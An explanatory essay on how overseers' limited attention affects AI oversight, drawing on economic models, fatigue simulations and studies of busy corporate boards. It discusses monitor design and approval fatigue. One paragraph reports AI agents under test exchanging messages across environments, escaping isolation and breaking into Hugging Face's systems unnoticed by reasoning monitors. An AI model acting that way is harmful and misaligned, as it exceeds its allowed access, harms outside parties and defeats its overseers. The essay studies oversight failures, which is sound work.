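# Overseers' limited attention and the quality of AI oversight

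## What overseers do and why their time matters

Human oversight of AI means making particular people responsible for watching an AI system, or the company that develops it, and for stepping in when something looks dangerous. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate human activity meant to reduce risk to a sufficient degree. They divide it into monitoring, which means checking the system's behaviour against a benchmark, and intervening, which may mean correcting an output, halting a process, escalating a case or redesigning the system. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, and AI developers rely on it in their safety policies.

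It is easy to write a rule that requires a named overseer for an AI system, but giving that person enough time is a separate problem, because most overseers have other work. How much does a named overseer's available time matter?

### Four kinds of overseer

An overseer is a person responsible for checking an AI system or its developer, with some power to question, delay or stop it. Overseers vary widely in how directly they deal with the system.

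The nearest overseer is the user who approves an AI agent's actions. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running commands on a computer. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or modified a file. The user sees the text of one proposed command and can stop it before it has any effect. The programming project itself competes for the user's time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Users approved 97% of the prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent submitted for approval. Inattention may explain part of that gap, though a plan also contains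 more to object to than a routine command does. Since August 2026, an automated check has reviewed actions by default in new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team subscriptions. The user now steps in when the agent asks for permission after a block, or when the check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

Employees of an AI developer review flagged behaviour and safety reports. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, possible incidents reach the company's staff through automated monitoring, colleagues, users' complaints, regulators or the press. Staff then decide whether the event counts as a safety incident and how severe it is, and a response team investigates and contains it.

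Overseers also review safety reports, which arrive less often than commands that need approval and take longer to read. Under the July 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic's policy for handling catastrophic risk, experts inside the company draft a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans for developing or deploying models go ahead. Approving these decisions is one of six duties the policy lists for the officer, who also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, checks major contracts against it, oversees its implementation and handles reports of noncompliance, so even an overseer who works only on safety has to divide their time. Testing teams face the same pressure. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened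 one of its assessment intervals from three months to six because it had found that the shorter cycle pushed teams towards frequent evaluations at the expense of more thorough ones.

A director on a safety committee works mostly from documents that other people wrote. After the two executives at Anthropic approve each Risk Report, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance, receive the report and the internal criticism of it. They must explicitly approve going ahead only when the case for it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' systems pose the risk anyway. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, executives accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Fortune (2025) reported that this committee can halt a release. Its members, however,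 serve part-time. Its chair, Zico Kolter, was running a university's machine learning department when OpenAI (2024) announced his appointment to the board.

Officials at public bodies are the overseers furthest from the AI systems. A typical task is to read a company's report of a serious incident. At OpenAI, staff first investigate, then determine whether the law requires them to report, and then send the authorities what they have gathered. The official therefore learns only of events that the company noticed, classed as incidents and judged reportable, unless a journalist or an injured party reveals them first. Officials can seldom intervene in a system directly, so they rely on penalties and conditions. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions from OpenAI when they let it restructure, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). Lawyers in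 a state attorney general's office also handle consumer fraud, competition cases and criminal appeals.

Gaube and colleagues similarly sort oversight into real-time checks on single outputs, systemic checks on how an AI system behaves over many tasks, and compliance checks that enforce laws and contracts. Directors do not fit neatly into any of these categories because they mostly oversee the people who do the checking.

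### Attention and the other things oversight needs

Attention is the time and mental effort an overseer gives to one matter and so cannot give to another. A time budget is how long the overseer has for a task.

An overseer who is short of time has to choose what to leave unread, and may choose by convenience instead of by risk. In a small study of exam marking, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gave twelve people with grading experience 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most participants began by regrading everything and found that they didn't have time. They then talked about checking only answers with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to go wrong, or the answers of students whom a harsh mark would fail. Some chose the answers that were easiest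 or most fun to check. The study was about interface design and did not measure how many errors participants caught, so it cannot show how many they missed because of the time limit.

Time is only one of the things an overseer needs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

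- **Causal power**, or authority: the person can change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that does not work is a "pseudo-option".
- **Epistemic access**, or information and expertise: the person knows enough about the risk, and about which action would reduce it.
- **Self-control**: the person can choose an action and carry it through, which includes keeping their mind on the job. Watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles may be so dull that a normal person's thoughts wander.
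- **Fitting intentions**, or motivation: the person wants to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues classify sustained attention as part of self-control, while Gaube and colleagues list available time as an organisational condition, alongside resources and clear responsibilities. A shortage of time also limits what overseers know. A director who has a long technical report but no time to read it before the meeting has access to the information but does not know it.

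Oversight can fail for lack of any of these, so more time will not always help. The binding constraint is the shortage that currently limits the result, so easing it improves oversight while easing the others does little. Consider a reviewer's catch rate, which is the share of dangerous items that she stops. (When Anthropic covertly presented a dangerous command to 1,053 paid testers, their catch rate was 13.6%.) Suppose that she receives 100 flagged items, ten of them dangerous, and has time to read 20, picked at random. She recognises nine in ten of the dangerous items she reads and can stop any that she recognises. On average she reads two dangerous items and stops 1.8 of them, a catch rate of 18%. Her binding constraint is attention, because doubling her hours would raise the catch rate to 36%, while training her to recognise every danger would raise it only to 20%.

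A colleague who has time for all 100 items but recognises only two dangers in ten has a catch rate of 20%, much the same as hers. Extra hours would help him only if reading more slowly let him recognise more dangers. An organisation cannot tell from the catch rate alone whether its overseers lack time or fail to recognise dangers.

The claim that attention is the binding constraint is therefore testable. If it is true of a group of overseers, giving them less time without changing their expertise, information, authority or motivation should make their oversight worse. Giving them more time should make it better, and giving them more of anything else should make little difference.

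An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows why nobody should assume that oversight fails for lack of time. AI agents that the company was testing got out of their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain recounts that a team at OpenAI had noticed as early as May that agents in separate environments were exchanging messages, but did not grasp what this meant. In late June, responders connected suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. The company's automated monitors of the models' reasoning did not run on those evaluations. People looked at least twice, and they most clearly lacked understanding and information. They may also have lacked the time to follow up an odd finding properly, but this is unclear from the published account.

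How much attention an overseer needs depends on the escalation rate, the share of an AI system's actions that go to a person for a decision. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day at an escalation rate of 20% produces 200 decisions, which take 100 minutes at half a minute each. At a rate of 2%, the decisions take only ten minutes, but only the automated filter checks the other 980 actions.

When overseers have more to review than they have time for but keep approving it, oversight can become nominal, meaning that a named person records an approval whether or not anyone examined the matter. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. An overseer with full power but no time can create the same illusion, and their approval looks the same in the log as one that followed a day of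 review.

### Why boards of directors are a useful comparison

Research that isolates the effect of overseers' time is scarce for AI. For company boards there is a great deal of it.

A board of directors is the group at the top of a company, normally elected by its shareholders. The directors appoint the chief executive, set their pay and can dismiss them. They also approve large decisions such as mergers, but leave daily management to managers. Some directors are managers themselves. An independent director is not employed by the company and has no significant business tie to it.

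Independent directors are part-time by design. A director who worked at the company full-time and lived on its salary would know far more about it, but would also have much more to lose by opposing the chief executive. Companies want directors whose income and reputation rest mainly on other work, such as running another firm, holding a professorship, or sitting on other boards. This makes them willing to object, but the other work takes up their time and limits how much they can find out about the company.

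Boards monitor managers and advise them. Monitoring includes going through the accounts, asking why a project failed, and replacing a chief executive who performs badly. Advising means helping managers make decisions, such as whether to enter a new market or whom to approach for finance. Directors divide their time between the two, but outside commitments may affect each differently. A seat on another board takes time from monitoring but can still make a director a better adviser, because it brings experience and contacts.

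AI oversight, as Gaube and colleagues define it, corresponds to the monitoring part of a board's work. A company's profits and share price reflect the board's advice as well as its monitoring, so a study that links directors' other commitments to profits is less informative about AI oversight than one that looks at misstated accounts or at whether boards dismiss failing executives.

The comparison between corporate directors and AI overseers is attractive because both are responsible for something they see only occasionally, and most of what they know about it comes from the people they are checking. Directors are also better documented. Listed companies in the United States publish who sits on their boards, which other listed companies those people serve and which directors missed many meetings, and researchers have spent decades comparing these records with what happened at the companies.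 Nothing like that exists for the employees who review an AI developer's flagged incidents.

### Where directors and AI reviewers differ

The board research covers the same job that a director on an AI company's safety committee does, but in another industry. It applies to a user approving commands only by analogy, and the analogy is weak in several places.

The most obvious difference between a company director and the user of a coding agent is the number of decisions they make. A board meets perhaps every month or two and takes a limited number of major decisions a year, whereas the user may face hundreds in a day. A distracted director skips some of the reading or misses a meeting, but a distracted user can keep clicking to approve actions without paying close attention to them. Anthropic calls this "approval fatigue".

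Overseers also differ in how quickly they must act. Directors usually get papers days ahead and can ask for more before deciding. But the agent waits for the user's answer, so every minute of scrutiny delays the user's own project. Incident reviewers at a developer are somewhere in between. They have time to investigate, but the system may still be running while they do.

Users and directors also make different types of decisions. A user judges whether a command deletes the wrong files, which usually has an answer, so an experimenter can plant a bad command and count who stops it. Directors judge whether a model is safe enough to release, using incomplete evidence that somebody has already arranged into an argument. Researchers can't put a hundred dangerous models before a board and compute its catch rate, so they have to rely on indirect signs of failure that may take years to appear. Directors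 also decide as a group, so one who has read the papers can partly make up for another who has not, while a user generally decides alone.

Employees who review safety reports make similar kinds of judgements to directors and have about as long to make them. But they work full-time for the company they may have to hold back, so their main limit is more likely than directors' to be motivation or authority rather than attention.

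## What theory predicts when overseers are short of time

Lack of motivation and lack of time are hard to tell apart in practice, because people tend to spend their hours on whatever brings them a reward. An overseer with 40 hours of duties and 30 hours to do them will neglect some, and which ones she neglects depends partly on whether anyone would notice.

### Which duty loses first

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built a widely used economic model of this choice. An employer hires a worker who has several duties. The employer cannot observe effort directly and sees only signals of it, such as sales figures or test scores, so the wage can depend only on those signals. The argument then runs as follows:

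1. The worker decides how much attention to give each duty, t₁ and t₂. Her personal cost depends only on the total, C(t₁ + t₂), and beyond a certain point each further hour costs her more than the last. An hour spent on one duty therefore makes an hour on the other more costly.
2. She doesn't dislike all work. Up to that point she will work for a flat wage, and she is willing to divide those hours however the employer asks.
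3. The employer now offers a bonus, α, for each hour's worth of measured performance on duty 2. Duty 1 produces no signal, so it can earn no bonus.
4. The worker puts each hour where it pays most. Duty 2 pays α and duty 1 pays nothing, so she spends all her time on duty 2 and stops when one more hour would cost her more than α.

Effort on the unmeasured duty falls to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder renovating a house. The owner can easily check whether the builder finishes on time, but not whether he was careful or gave good advice. If the job is worthless without care, the owner does best to pay a flat fee and offer no bonus for punctuality. Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores make much the same argument.

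Total neglect follows from the assumptions that hours are interchangeable and that, once a bonus is offered, the worker cares about nothing else. A conscientious person would keep up some effort on the unmeasured duty, but she would still be tempted to favour the measured one.

The quality of monitoring is very hard to measure. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time, and her one mistake may be discovered months later or never. A director who studies an audit report and finds nothing wrong has the same visible result as a colleague who never opened it. Meeting attendance, however, is on the public record, so the model suggests that a director under pressure will stop preparing for meetings before she stops going to them.

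### A director with two boards

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a worker with outside business of her own. Their analysis fits a director of company B who also sits on the board of company A. Let v′ be the reward that the next hour at A brings her, α the reward for an hour of monitoring at B, and C′ the personal cost of one more hour of work. The rewards may be money, reputation or the satisfaction of doing the job properly. She divides her time so that

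v′(hours at A) = α = C′(total hours).

Suppose an hour at B is always worth 4 units to her. The first hour at A is worth 10, and each further hour there is worth half a unit less than the one before. She works at A until another hour there is worth only 4, which takes 12 hours a month, and spends the rest of her time at B. If she works 30 hours a month, B gets 18.

Then A receives a takeover bid, and every hour there becomes worth 6 units more. She now works 24 hours at A and 6 at B. Her total hours do not rise, because the reward at B still determines when she stops working. B has lost two-thirds of the time she used to spend there, although nothing at B has changed. The bid is an attention shock, an outside event that suddenly takes up a director's time.

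Company B can respond by rewarding monitoring more or by restricting her other work. Monitoring is hard to reward when nobody can measure it, so Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that employers should restrict outside activities most where performance is hardest to measure. An employer can safely give a salesperson on commission more freedom than an official on a fixed salary. An employer may even be right to forbid the more valuable of two outside activities if it would take too much time. By that reasoning, a prestigious second board could be a bigger problem for B than an obscure one.

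Their analysis of job design supports the same conclusion. An employer with two workers should give the hard-to-measure duties to one and the easy-to-measure duties to the other, so that strong incentives for the easy-to-measure duties do not draw time from the rest. An engineer with a launch deadline is therefore a poor choice to review the safety of the launch.

### A queue or a quicker look

Many overseers review a stream of similar items, such as flagged conversations or incident reports. When more items arrive than a reviewer can comfortably handle, either the items wait or each one gets less time.

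Suppose that every item gets its full review, however long the wait. One reviewer takes the items in order. They arrive at random, and the length of each review is random too, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The mean time from an item's arrival to the decision on it is

s / (1 − ρ),

where s is the average review time and ρ is the share of the reviewer's capacity in use. A ten-minute review takes 50 minutes from arrival to decision at 80% use, and 200 minutes at 95%. The reviewer handles 4.8 items an hour in the first case and 5.7 in the second, so 19% more work makes the delay four times as long. At 100% the queue grows without limit.

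Delays build up when items arrive close together or take unusually long to review, because a reviewer with little idle time cannot catch up quickly. If every review took exactly ten minutes, the mean time from an item's arrival to the end of its review would drop from 200 minutes to 105 at 95% use. Leaving a reviewer idle for a fifth of the day keeps the wait short, though the reviewer may look underused.

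A queue is easy to notice because a manager can count the items and the people waiting will complain. Often, though, the queue may not grow, because the board meets on a fixed date or the agent cannot continue until its user answers. Reviewers then have to spend less time on each item. A reviewer with an eight-hour day can give ten minutes each to 48 items, five minutes to 96, or one minute to 480. In all three cases, her records list every item as cleared on the day it arrived.

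Operations researchers have studied work of this kind, in which the worker decides when a task is finished. Organisations normally absorb a surge of work by holding spare capacity, keeping stock or making people wait. *Operations Systems with Discretionary Task Completion* adds a fourth option, letting quality fall. In the paper's models, adding capacity can increase congestion. This could happen if workers use the extra capacity to do each task more thoroughly. An organisation that hires a second reviewer and finds the backlog unchanged may therefore have gained better reviews.

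Hurrying can also be the right choice. *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) models someone who runs a series of imperfect tests on each customer while others wait. Her best policy is to keep testing while her confidence in a diagnosis is within a certain range, and to decide once it leaves that range. The range should narrow as the queue lengthens. For instance, she might at first keep testing while she is between 5% and 95% sure that a customer has a fault, but with a longer queue continue only while she is between 20% and 80% sure. She should sometimes even settle on a diagnosis that the test results point against, but only if others are waiting.

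A diligent reviewer can sensibly check less carefully when the workload is heavy. Whether this is sensible in AI oversight depends on how the harm from a missed danger compares with the harm from a delay. If a missed danger could be catastrophic and a delay would take up an hour of somebody's work, the reviewer should keep looking even when the queue is long. People do not reliably find the right balance. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* describes a laboratory test of rules for when to stop checking, which found biases in participants' decisions.

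### A reviewer who tires

The models so far treat the reviewer's last hour as being as good as her first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption for a person who approves the actions of an AI coding agent. An automated guard gives every action a risk score. It allows actions below a threshold and escalates the others to the reviewer, whose reliability is

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C)).

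Here r(ℓ) is the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action, ℓ is the number of reviews she has already done, and C is her capacity, the number she can do before she begins to tire. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and the minimum, r_min, at 0.2. If her capacity is 25, she stops every dangerous action until she has done 25 reviews. After 45 reviews she stops 60% of them, and from 65 onwards she stops only 20%.

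Turan ran this simulated reviewer on 125 agent actions, most chosen to be difficult, and varied the guard's threshold for escalation. A dangerous action can get through because the guard allowed it or because the tired reviewer approved it. When the guard escalates more actions, it misses fewer dangerous ones, but the reviewer misses more.

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through at full escalation |
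|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, escalating 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating every action let 57% through. When Turan instead scored the guard as if the reviewer never tired and always decided correctly, the best-scoring policy was to escalate almost everything.

An extra review can reduce the number of dangerous items an overseer catches. At a capacity of 25, reliability declines over 40 reviews. One more item early in the session moves every later item back by one place, which lowers reliability by two percentage points on each of those 40. If one in ten of them is dangerous, the overseer catches 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 fewer dangerous items on average. The extra item is therefore worth escalating only if its own chance of being dangerous is above 8%.

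The harm also depends on the order of the items. If the reviewer could start with the highest risk scores, extra routine items could not tire her before she reached the important ones. Full escalation would then never do worse in this model. A team reviewing yesterday's incident reports can sort them this way, but a user who answers an agent's requests as they arrive cannot.

These results come from a simulation, and their shape follows from the assumption that the reviewer tires. Turan acknowledges this and proposes a study to fit the curve to real people. The simulated reviewer never recovers during a session. She also makes no mistakes while fresh, which is optimistic. One author judged which actions were dangerous and labelled two-thirds of them that way, a far larger share than a user would normally meet.

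Turan also had three AI personas, standing in for human raters, label the same actions. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The most relaxed persona labeled 87 of the actions safe, while the most cautious labeled 45 safe. The table therefore illustrates how more oversight could make a system less safe, but it can't be used to choose an escalation rate.

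### The work behind the fatigue model

Turan's model draws on research into learning to defer, which means training an AI system to decide which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a person. Most of that research treats the person's accuracy as constant. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) lets accuracy vary with the number of cases the person has already handled. It cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when a typical load is 50.

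Their simulated expert warms up before tiring. In one of their examples, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% after a twentieth of the session and then falls towards 70%. In a session of 200 cases, the peak would come at the tenth case, and half of the decline would have happened by the 75th. Only cases the system passes to the expert add to fatigue, and each session starts afresh, as if after a night's sleep. If real reviewers warm up like this, one who sees only a handful of items a day may never reach peak accuracy.

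Zhang and colleagues trained a system to consider the expert's workload when deciding whether to defer. On four sets of images, it was more accurate than methods that assume the expert's accuracy is constant, whatever share of the cases the AI handled alone. But the experts' accuracy in the test followed the same kind of curve that the system had trained on, so the result shows that allowing for fatigue helps if people tire in roughly this way, not how quickly they tire.

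A simpler approach is to limit each person's workload. If one analyst is better than the AI and all her colleagues, a rule based only on accuracy will send her every case, which is more than she could finish. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) cap the number of cases each analyst receives and find the assignment with the lowest expected cost of errors. In tests with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, this cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. Their model keeps each analyst's skill constant, so it covers limited hours but not fatigue.

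*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) assumes no particular curve for how a reviewer's accuracy changes over time. Its system tracks the reviewer's recent record of right and wrong answers and sends her fewer cases when the record worsens. It therefore allows for people whose accuracy changes in different ways, such as a reviewer who recovers after lunch or the radiologists whose specificity fell by 11 percentage points within a morning. The system also needs somebody to establish later whether the reviewer's decisions were right. A hospital may be able to do that for many diagnoses, but an organisation that oversees AI agents often cannot, because most wrong approvals never come to light.

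### Why busy overseers might be better ones

An hour of oversight may be worth more from some overseers than from others, a difference this section has so far ignored. Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen, in *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), gave a reason to expect this on company boards. A record of good monitoring raises an outside director's standing and value to other companies, so they offer that director more seats. On this view, a busy director, usually defined as one with three or more seats, is likely to be more capable than average and has more reputation to lose.

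The argument holds only if other companies can tell who monitored well, which is hard to observe. If chief executives influence appointments, a reputation for causing no trouble may also win seats. Even if the argument is right, directors can still be overloaded. An able director with five seats may monitor better than a mediocre one with a single seat, but worse than she did when she had two.

Knowledge gained on one board may be useful on another. Alexander Ljungqvist and Konrad Raff call this a monitoring synergy, and *Busy Directors*, a summary published by the European Corporate Governance Institute, explains their model. A director who has just dealt with an accounting problem at one company may know where to look for it at a second. A positive synergy makes her a better monitor at both. When the synergy is negative, more work at one company leads her to monitor the other less. In the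 earlier example, the director's time at company B fell from 18 hours to 6, so she would have to become three times as effective per hour to make up the loss.

The effect on a company also depends on the other directors. They may work harder when a colleague is distracted, or they may ease off because their own efforts achieve less without hers. In Ljungqvist and Raff's data on US companies, the other directors on average also did less when a colleague was distracted. At companies in crisis, however, they did more, probably because a lapse would have done so much harm.

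Ljungqvist and Raff use these results to argue against uniform limits on how many boards a director can serve on. But the share of S&P 500 companies that restrict their directors' other board seats rose from 27% in 2006 to 74% in 2016.

Synergies are plausible for some overseers of AI. A specialist who tests several developers' models may recognise a failure at one company that she first saw at another, if confidentiality rules let her use what she knows. Synergies are much less plausible for a user approving commands, who learns little from the three-hundredth approval that would help with the next.

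### Predictions that data can test

The theories disagree about enough observable things for evidence to help choose between them.

- If time is the binding constraint, an attention shock should make the same director monitor less well, and a bigger shock should do more damage. Ability cannot explain such a decline, because the shock leaves it unchanged. If there are positive synergies, her monitoring should hold up or improve when the two companies have similar problems.
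- Overseers who are short of time should neglect unmeasured duties first. Directors should go on attending meetings that they have not prepared for, and inspectors with a quota should complete the required number of cases but find less in each.
- Rewarding reviewers for speed should lower their catch rate even if their hours and workload stay the same.
- Where items can wait, a heavier workload should lengthen the queue and leave the catch rate alone. Where items cannot wait, it should shorten reviews and lower the catch rate without creating a backlog.
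- If reviewers tire as Turan assumes, their catch rate should fall as a session goes on. For extra escalation to be harmful, the fall must also be steep enough that each added review costs more catches later than it brings. A gentle decline would make additional reviews less useful but still worth having.
- A simple comparison of companies with busy and less busy boards could come out either way, even if every director monitors worse with each added seat, because the directors with the most seats may have been the best monitors to begin with.

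## Comparisons of companies with busy and less busy boards

The simplest way to test whether busy directors monitor badly is to compare companies whose directors hold many board seats with companies whose directors hold few. Large, established companies seem to get weaker monitoring when at least half of their outside directors are busy, and investors value them slightly less, but young companies seem to benefit from busy directors. These comparisons cannot establish that a lack of time causes either result.

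### Pay, company value and fraud suits

In *Corporate governance, chief executive officer compensation, and firm performance*, Core, Holthausen and Larcker (1999) examined what 205 large US companies paid their chief executives between 1982 and 1984. They chose pay because boards set it often and researchers can observe it. After allowing for company size, performance, risk and other ordinary influences on pay, they found that chief executives earned more where outside directors served on more than three other boards.

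Core and colleagues tested whether these companies paid their chief executives more because they needed better ones. They estimated how much of each executive's pay was associated with features of the board and the company's ownership. Companies where this part was larger later performed worse, which makes overpayment a better explanation than talent. But the estimate combined directors' seats on other boards with features such as the size of the board and whether the chief executive chaired it, so it doesn't show how much busy directors contributed to the poor performance.

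Ferris, Jagannathan and Pritchard (2003), in *Too Busy to Mind the Business?*, found no harm from busy boards. They studied the 1995 boards of 3,190 US companies with assets of at least $100 million. Of the directors, 84% had only one seat in the sample and about 6% had three or more. In their main test, they compared the average number of seats per director with the company's market-to-book ratio two years later. This ratio is roughly what investors think a company is worth divided by the accounting value of its assets, and researchers often use it to judge how much value the managers and the board add. The ratio was 0.07 higher for each extra seat that directors held on average, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

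Ferris and colleagues also looked at committee work in a random sample of 300 companies. At the larger ones, directors with three or more seats sat on an average of 1.69 committees, compared with 1.39 for other directors, and their committees met more often in total. This is weak evidence that they were doing their job well, because committee membership is a visible duty that overstretched directors can be expected to keep up. Ferris and colleagues acknowledge that their data did not measure how hard anyone worked. Later studies cited in *Better directors or distracted directors?* (Ferris, Jayaraman and Liao, 2018) found that directors with several seats missed more board meetings and served on fewer committees.

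In this research, misstated accounts are the closest equivalent to a danger that an overseer missed. Ferris and colleagues compared 133 companies that faced securities fraud suits between 1996 and 1998 with 133 companies from the same industries that did not. Outside directors held an average of 1.98 board seats at the sued companies and 1.86 at the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for other differences between the companies, the link between outside directors' seats and lawsuits was positive but weak. Lawsuits are only allegations, however. An earlier study by Mark Beasley, which Ferris and colleagues cite, used frauds that led to action by the US securities regulator and found that they were more common at companies where outside directors held more seats.

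### When at least half the outside directors are busy

Fich and Shivdasani (2006), in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, studied 508 of the largest US industrial companies from 1989 to 1995. They counted an outside director as busy if she held three or more board seats at listed companies, and a board as busy if at least half of its outside directors were. By this definition, 52% of outside directors and 21% of boards were busy. They estimated the effect of busy boards on company value and profits by following each company over time, which removes lasting differences between companies, such as their history or what they sell.

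A company's market-to-book ratio was about 0.04 lower when its board was busy. For a company valued at twice its book assets, that is 2% of its value. The figure in the paper's conclusion is 4.2%, which would be right only for a company worth exactly its book value. Return on assets was also lower, by 0.24 percentage points. Fich and Shivdasani also tried Core and colleagues' rule, which counts a retired director as busy only if they hold six or more seats. The difference in market-to-book was about the same, though less certain.

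These effects are small. Busy and less busy boards differed much more in how they treated failing chief executives, which is a more direct sign of monitoring than company value. Fich and Shivdasani used press reports and executives' ages to separate dismissals from ordinary departures. They estimated how much a 50% fall in profitability, relative to the industry, raised the chance that a board would dismiss its chief executive.

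| Type of board | Rise in the chance of dismissal (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Not busy | 3.52 |
| Busy | 0.59 |
| Independent and not busy | 6.94 |
| Independent and busy | 1.54 |

A board counts as independent here if at least half of its directors are outsiders, who are supposed to be more willing to oppose a chief executive. Yet Fich and Shivdasani found no detectable difference between independent but busy boards and insider-dominated boards in how readily they dismissed a chief executive after poor results. Independence had a detectable benefit only when most of the outside directors held fewer than three board seats.

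The sample contained only 58 dismissals, though. If they were spread evenly across companies, busy boards made about 12 of them, so a few different decisions could have changed the estimates a lot. The evidence is strong enough to doubt that independent directors oversee well when they lack time, but not to conclude that busy outsiders are as passive as insiders.

Fich and Shivdasani also measured how share prices moved on the day a company announced that a director was leaving, or that a director had joined another board. They subtracted the movement they would have expected based on how the overall market moved.

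| Event | Cases | Average change in share price |
|---|---|---|
| A director who is not busy leaves | 198 | +0.90% |
| A busy director leaves | 45 | +1.33% |
| A busy director leaves, and the board is still busy | 27 | +0.73% |
| A busy director leaves, and the board is no longer busy | 18 | +2.23% |
| A director joins another board and becomes busy | 106 | −1.04% |
| A director joins another board, and this makes the first board busy | 23 | −1.8% |

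Shares rose when any director left voluntarily, so only the extra 0.43 percentage points can reflect the busy directors' workload. The falls in the last two rows are better evidence, because they happened at the director's existing company, where little had changed except how much other work she had. These figures measure what investors expected, which may differ from how well the directors monitored.

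An extreme case is Elaine Chao, who sat on six boards when the press reported in December 2000 that she would join the US cabinet. Shares in all six companies rose, beating the market by an average of 3.8%. Investors may have welcomed the departure of an overloaded director, or they may have hoped the companies would benefit from having an ally in the cabinet.

### Why the two studies disagree

Fich and Shivdasani attribute the disagreement with Ferris and colleagues mainly to the use of averages. In 1993 MGM Grand had three outside directors, who held eight, two and one board seats. Clorox had six, who held five, four, three, two, one and one. MGM Grand's directors held more seats on average (3.7 against 2.7), but only one of the three was busy, compared with half of those at Clorox. A single director with eight seats raises a board's average, but the other directors may still have time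 for their work.

Fich and Shivdasani also used the average number of board seats as a measure for their 508 companies and found no clear link with company value. The companies and statistical method were the same, so the change in result came from the choice of measure.

The choice of measure may not fully explain the different results. Ferris and colleagues also tried the share of directors with three or more seats and report results similar to those for the average. However, most of their companies were smaller, and on average only 15% of a board's members held that many seats, so few boards can have reached half. If monitoring suffers only when too few colleagues are free to cover for the busy ones, their sample was unlikely to show it. Fich and Shivdasani found some support for such a threshold. Busy directors were associated with a larger loss of value once they made up half of the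 outside directors, although the evidence for this difference was borderline. Still, a result deserves less confidence if it depends on which reasonable measure the researcher picks.

The two teams also disagree about how share prices respond when a company appoints a busy director. Ferris and colleagues found that shares rose by 2.12% on average at 41 companies that appointed their first busy director, and by 0.41% at 84 companies where the number of busy directors increased. Fich and Shivdasani treat the 41 as part of the 84, and calculate that shares must have fallen by an average of 1.22% at the other 43, which already had a busy director. But Ferris and colleagues describe the two groups as separate. If they are, the calculation is wrong, and appointing another busy director had no clear effect on share prices.

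### Companies that benefit from busy directors

Companies that have just gone public have little experience with investors and regulators, and rely on their directors for advice. Field, Lowry and Mkrtchyan (2013), in *Are busy boards detrimental?*, found that busy boards are common at these companies and add to their value. The benefit extended to all but the most established companies, and was smallest at those in the Forbes 500, a list of the largest US companies. Field and colleagues think these large companies need monitoring more than advice.

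Fich and Shivdasani drew their sample from the Forbes lists, so both findings can be true. Field and colleagues accept that busy directors may be worse monitors, but argue that young companies benefit enough from their experience and contacts to make up for it. An overseer who only checks and never advises can't make up for lost time this way.

Ferris, Jayaraman and Liao found a similar pattern outside the United States. Their data cover 20,612 company-years from 1999 to 2012, and they define busy directors and busy boards as Fich and Shivdasani do. Busy boards made up 68% of the sample. A company whose independent directors were all busy had a market-to-book ratio about 0.05 lower than a company with no busy directors, a difference of 5% of the median. (The paper describes this as the effect of a one-percent increase in busy directors, but the variable runs from zero to one, so the estimate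 compares having none with having all.) Return on assets was about two percentage points lower. The evidence for both effects was borderline.

Among companies up to seven years old, the effect on value was reversed. Those whose independent directors were all busy had market-to-book ratios about 0.18 higher. This advantage disappeared among companies 11 or more years old.

Studies of single countries disagree even more. According to the review by Ferris, Jayaraman and Liao, companies with busy directors had better results in Italy and Colombia and worse results in Germany, while two studies of India reached opposite conclusions. In Australia, companies with busy directors paid their chief executives more and responded less to poor performance. In the United States, *Going Overboard?* (Cashman, Gillan and Jun, 2012) also linked busier boards to worse performance.

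The number of seats a director holds is only a rough guide to the attention any one company gets, because she may not be equally distracted on all her boards. Ronald Masulis and Shawn Mobbs (2014), in *Independent Director Incentives*, found that directors with several seats put more effort into the more prestigious ones. Boards were also more likely to force out a chief executive after poor performance when more of their independent directors regarded the seat as one of their better ones. The same person may therefore be attentive at a large company and neglect a small one. The two-board model in the previous section predicts this if a prestigious board offers a bigger reward for each hour.

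### More monitoring work on the same board

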